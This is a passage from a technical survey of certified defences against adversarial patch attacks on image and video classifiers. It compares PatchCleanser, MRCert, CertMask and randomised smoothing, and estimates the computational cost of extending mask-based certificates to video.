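This rule doesn't look safe against an attacker who knows it. Suppose six masks hide the patch and give "dog", and the attacker makes one more mask give "dog" and all the others "cat". "Dog" then appears seven times, and the defence returns "cat". The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover every position, but not that the voting rule withstands such a patch. The certified accuracy was even higher with single coverage, where the attacker can influence nearly every vote. The 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues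 measured for a defence that only guarantees to detect a patch, which is an easier task. CertMask's speed advantage is also doubtful at this size, because its formula gives 1,176 masked images, while PatchCleanser needs at most 666.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses images that are already patched when the defence receives them. PatchCleanser's certificate requires every masked copy to get the same label as the unmasked image, which can't happen if a patch has fooled the classifier and one mask removes it. MRCert looks for a first mask under which no three further masks change the label. If such a mask exists and the image contains at most one patch of the assumed size, the defence gives the same label as it would have without the patch.

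In a test on 500 ImageNet images attacked with 32 × 32 patches, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 24.8% of the images that fooled the undefended classifier. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them. But MRCert certified fewer clean images, 39.5% compared with PatchCURE's 53.4%, because its labels have to stay correct under more masks.

### Randomised smoothing and its radius

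Randomised smoothing, which Wu and colleagues tested against glasses and stickers, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this label can't change under any perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

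Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of any other label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.64. The defender estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a high probability that the defender chooses.

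A 32 × 32 colour patch has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. Changing them all from 0 to 1 gives an L2 length of √3,072, or about 55. On a mid-grey background, each value can change by at most 0.5, so the greatest length is about 28. The first three columns below are Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results. We calculated the last column by spreading the radius evenly over the patch.

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Change allowed to each value in a 32 × 32 patch |
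|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 2/255 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 5/255 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 9/255 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 14/255 |

Even the largest of these radii covers only a faint patch. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised certified accuracy at the 0.5 radius to 56%, but reports no ImageNet radius above 3.5. Even a classifier that labelled 99% of noisy copies correctly would need noise with a standard deviation of about 24 times the full colour range to reach a radius of 55, and that much noise would make the image unrecognisable.

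Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone can't support a larger guarantee, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer. A particular smoothed model may still resist a patch, as Wu and colleagues' did on many stop signs, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this.

### Attacks that the masks don't cover

PatchCleanser's proof holds only if one of its masks covers the whole patch. Masks designed for a 32 × 32 patch still cover a 40 × 40 patch in about two-thirds of its possible positions, but the attacker can choose one of the others. Defenders can assume a larger patch, which barely lowers clean accuracy but reduces certified accuracy, as the table of patch sizes shows.

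Defending against two patches requires a mask set that contains every pair of masks, and certification then has to check every combination of up to four masks. With 36 basic masks, that is 66,711 masked images. Large patches also leave too little of the image visible. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor a rival method could certify any image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels or more.

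No small square mask can cover AF, the attack on the border of each frame. But the border's position is fixed, so a defender who knows its maximum width can always blank it out. The attacked and clean clips are then identical, and certified accuracy equals clean accuracy on the remaining picture. Blanking the border that Lo and Patel use removes about a third of each frame. This defence needs no search over masks and works on video unchanged, but the guarantee fails if the attacked border is even one pixel wider than the blanked one.

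Coloured light and PGD on every pixel both alter pixels outside any mask that doesn't cover the whole image. PatchCleanser's proof requires masked copies of the attacked and clean images to match, so it doesn't apply to these attacks, and adding more masks can't fix this. Its classifier also isn't trained against small changes, so it would probably fail as other undefended models do.

Smoothing's guarantee doesn't cover PGD at the usual strength either. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' table.

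### Guarantees for video

No certified defence of video classifiers against patches appears to have been published, and Lyu and colleagues still list video as future work. The existing guarantees for video cover other changes. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) calculates how far the optical flow can change without altering the classifier's answer. *Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) extends randomised smoothing to video, but the "patches" in its subtitle are pieces of the input, not attacks. A smoothing radius helps even less on video than on images, because ROA can change a 40-frame clip by up to about 329 in L2 norm.

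Applying an uncertified image defence to every frame is not an adequate substitute for a certified defence. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023) tested two such image defences, one that suppresses strong local gradients and one that treats the patch as a watermark to remove. Neither stopped the attack, and both damaged the clean video enough to make the attack more effective.

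PatchCleanser's proof could be extended to video because it places no restrictions on the classifier, but nobody has tested such a defence. Each mask would become a track made up of one mask position per frame, and every allowed patch would have to be covered by at least one track in every frame. The amount of computation depends on how freely the patch can move. The figures below follow from PatchCleanser's formulas for a 30 × 30 patch in a 40-frame clip of 112 × 112 pixels, with 36 mask positions per frame.

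| Movement of the patch | Mask tracks | Masked clips needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 666 |
| Drifts within a 50 × 50 square | 36 | 666 |
| Straight line at constant speed | 1,296 | 840,456 |
| New position in every frame, as in ROA | about 10⁶² | out of reach |

For a patch that stays still, each mask is 43 pixels wide and hides 15% of every frame. To allow for drift, the defender can treat the whole 50 × 50 square as the patch. This needs no extra computation, but each mask is then 60 pixels wide and hides 29% of the frame. A certificate requires correct answers with two such masks in place, which might leave few actions recognisable.

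For straight-line movement, the defender pairs each of the 36 starting positions with each of the 36 final positions, which gives 1,296 tracks. If a mask covers the patch in the first and last frames, it also covers it in the frames between, apart from rounding errors, which one extra pixel of width can absorb. At an assumed 20 milliseconds per clip, the first round would take 26 seconds and a certificate would take almost five hours. A patch on a cup that someone lifts, turns and puts down would need many more tracks, because its path is more complicated and its apparent size changes.

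Xiang and colleagues suggest saving time on video by defending only some of the frames. If the network processes many frames together, the defender would have to discard the undefended frames, because a patch in any of them could affect its output.

Tracking a suspicious object could reduce the number of masks to a few, but the tracker would work from frames that the attacker has altered. Unless the tracker had its own guarantee, a patch could mislead it and end up outside the mask. Video compression is also a problem for physical patches, because it can spread traces of the patch to pixels outside the mask and to later frames, and the proof assumes that those pixels are unchanged.
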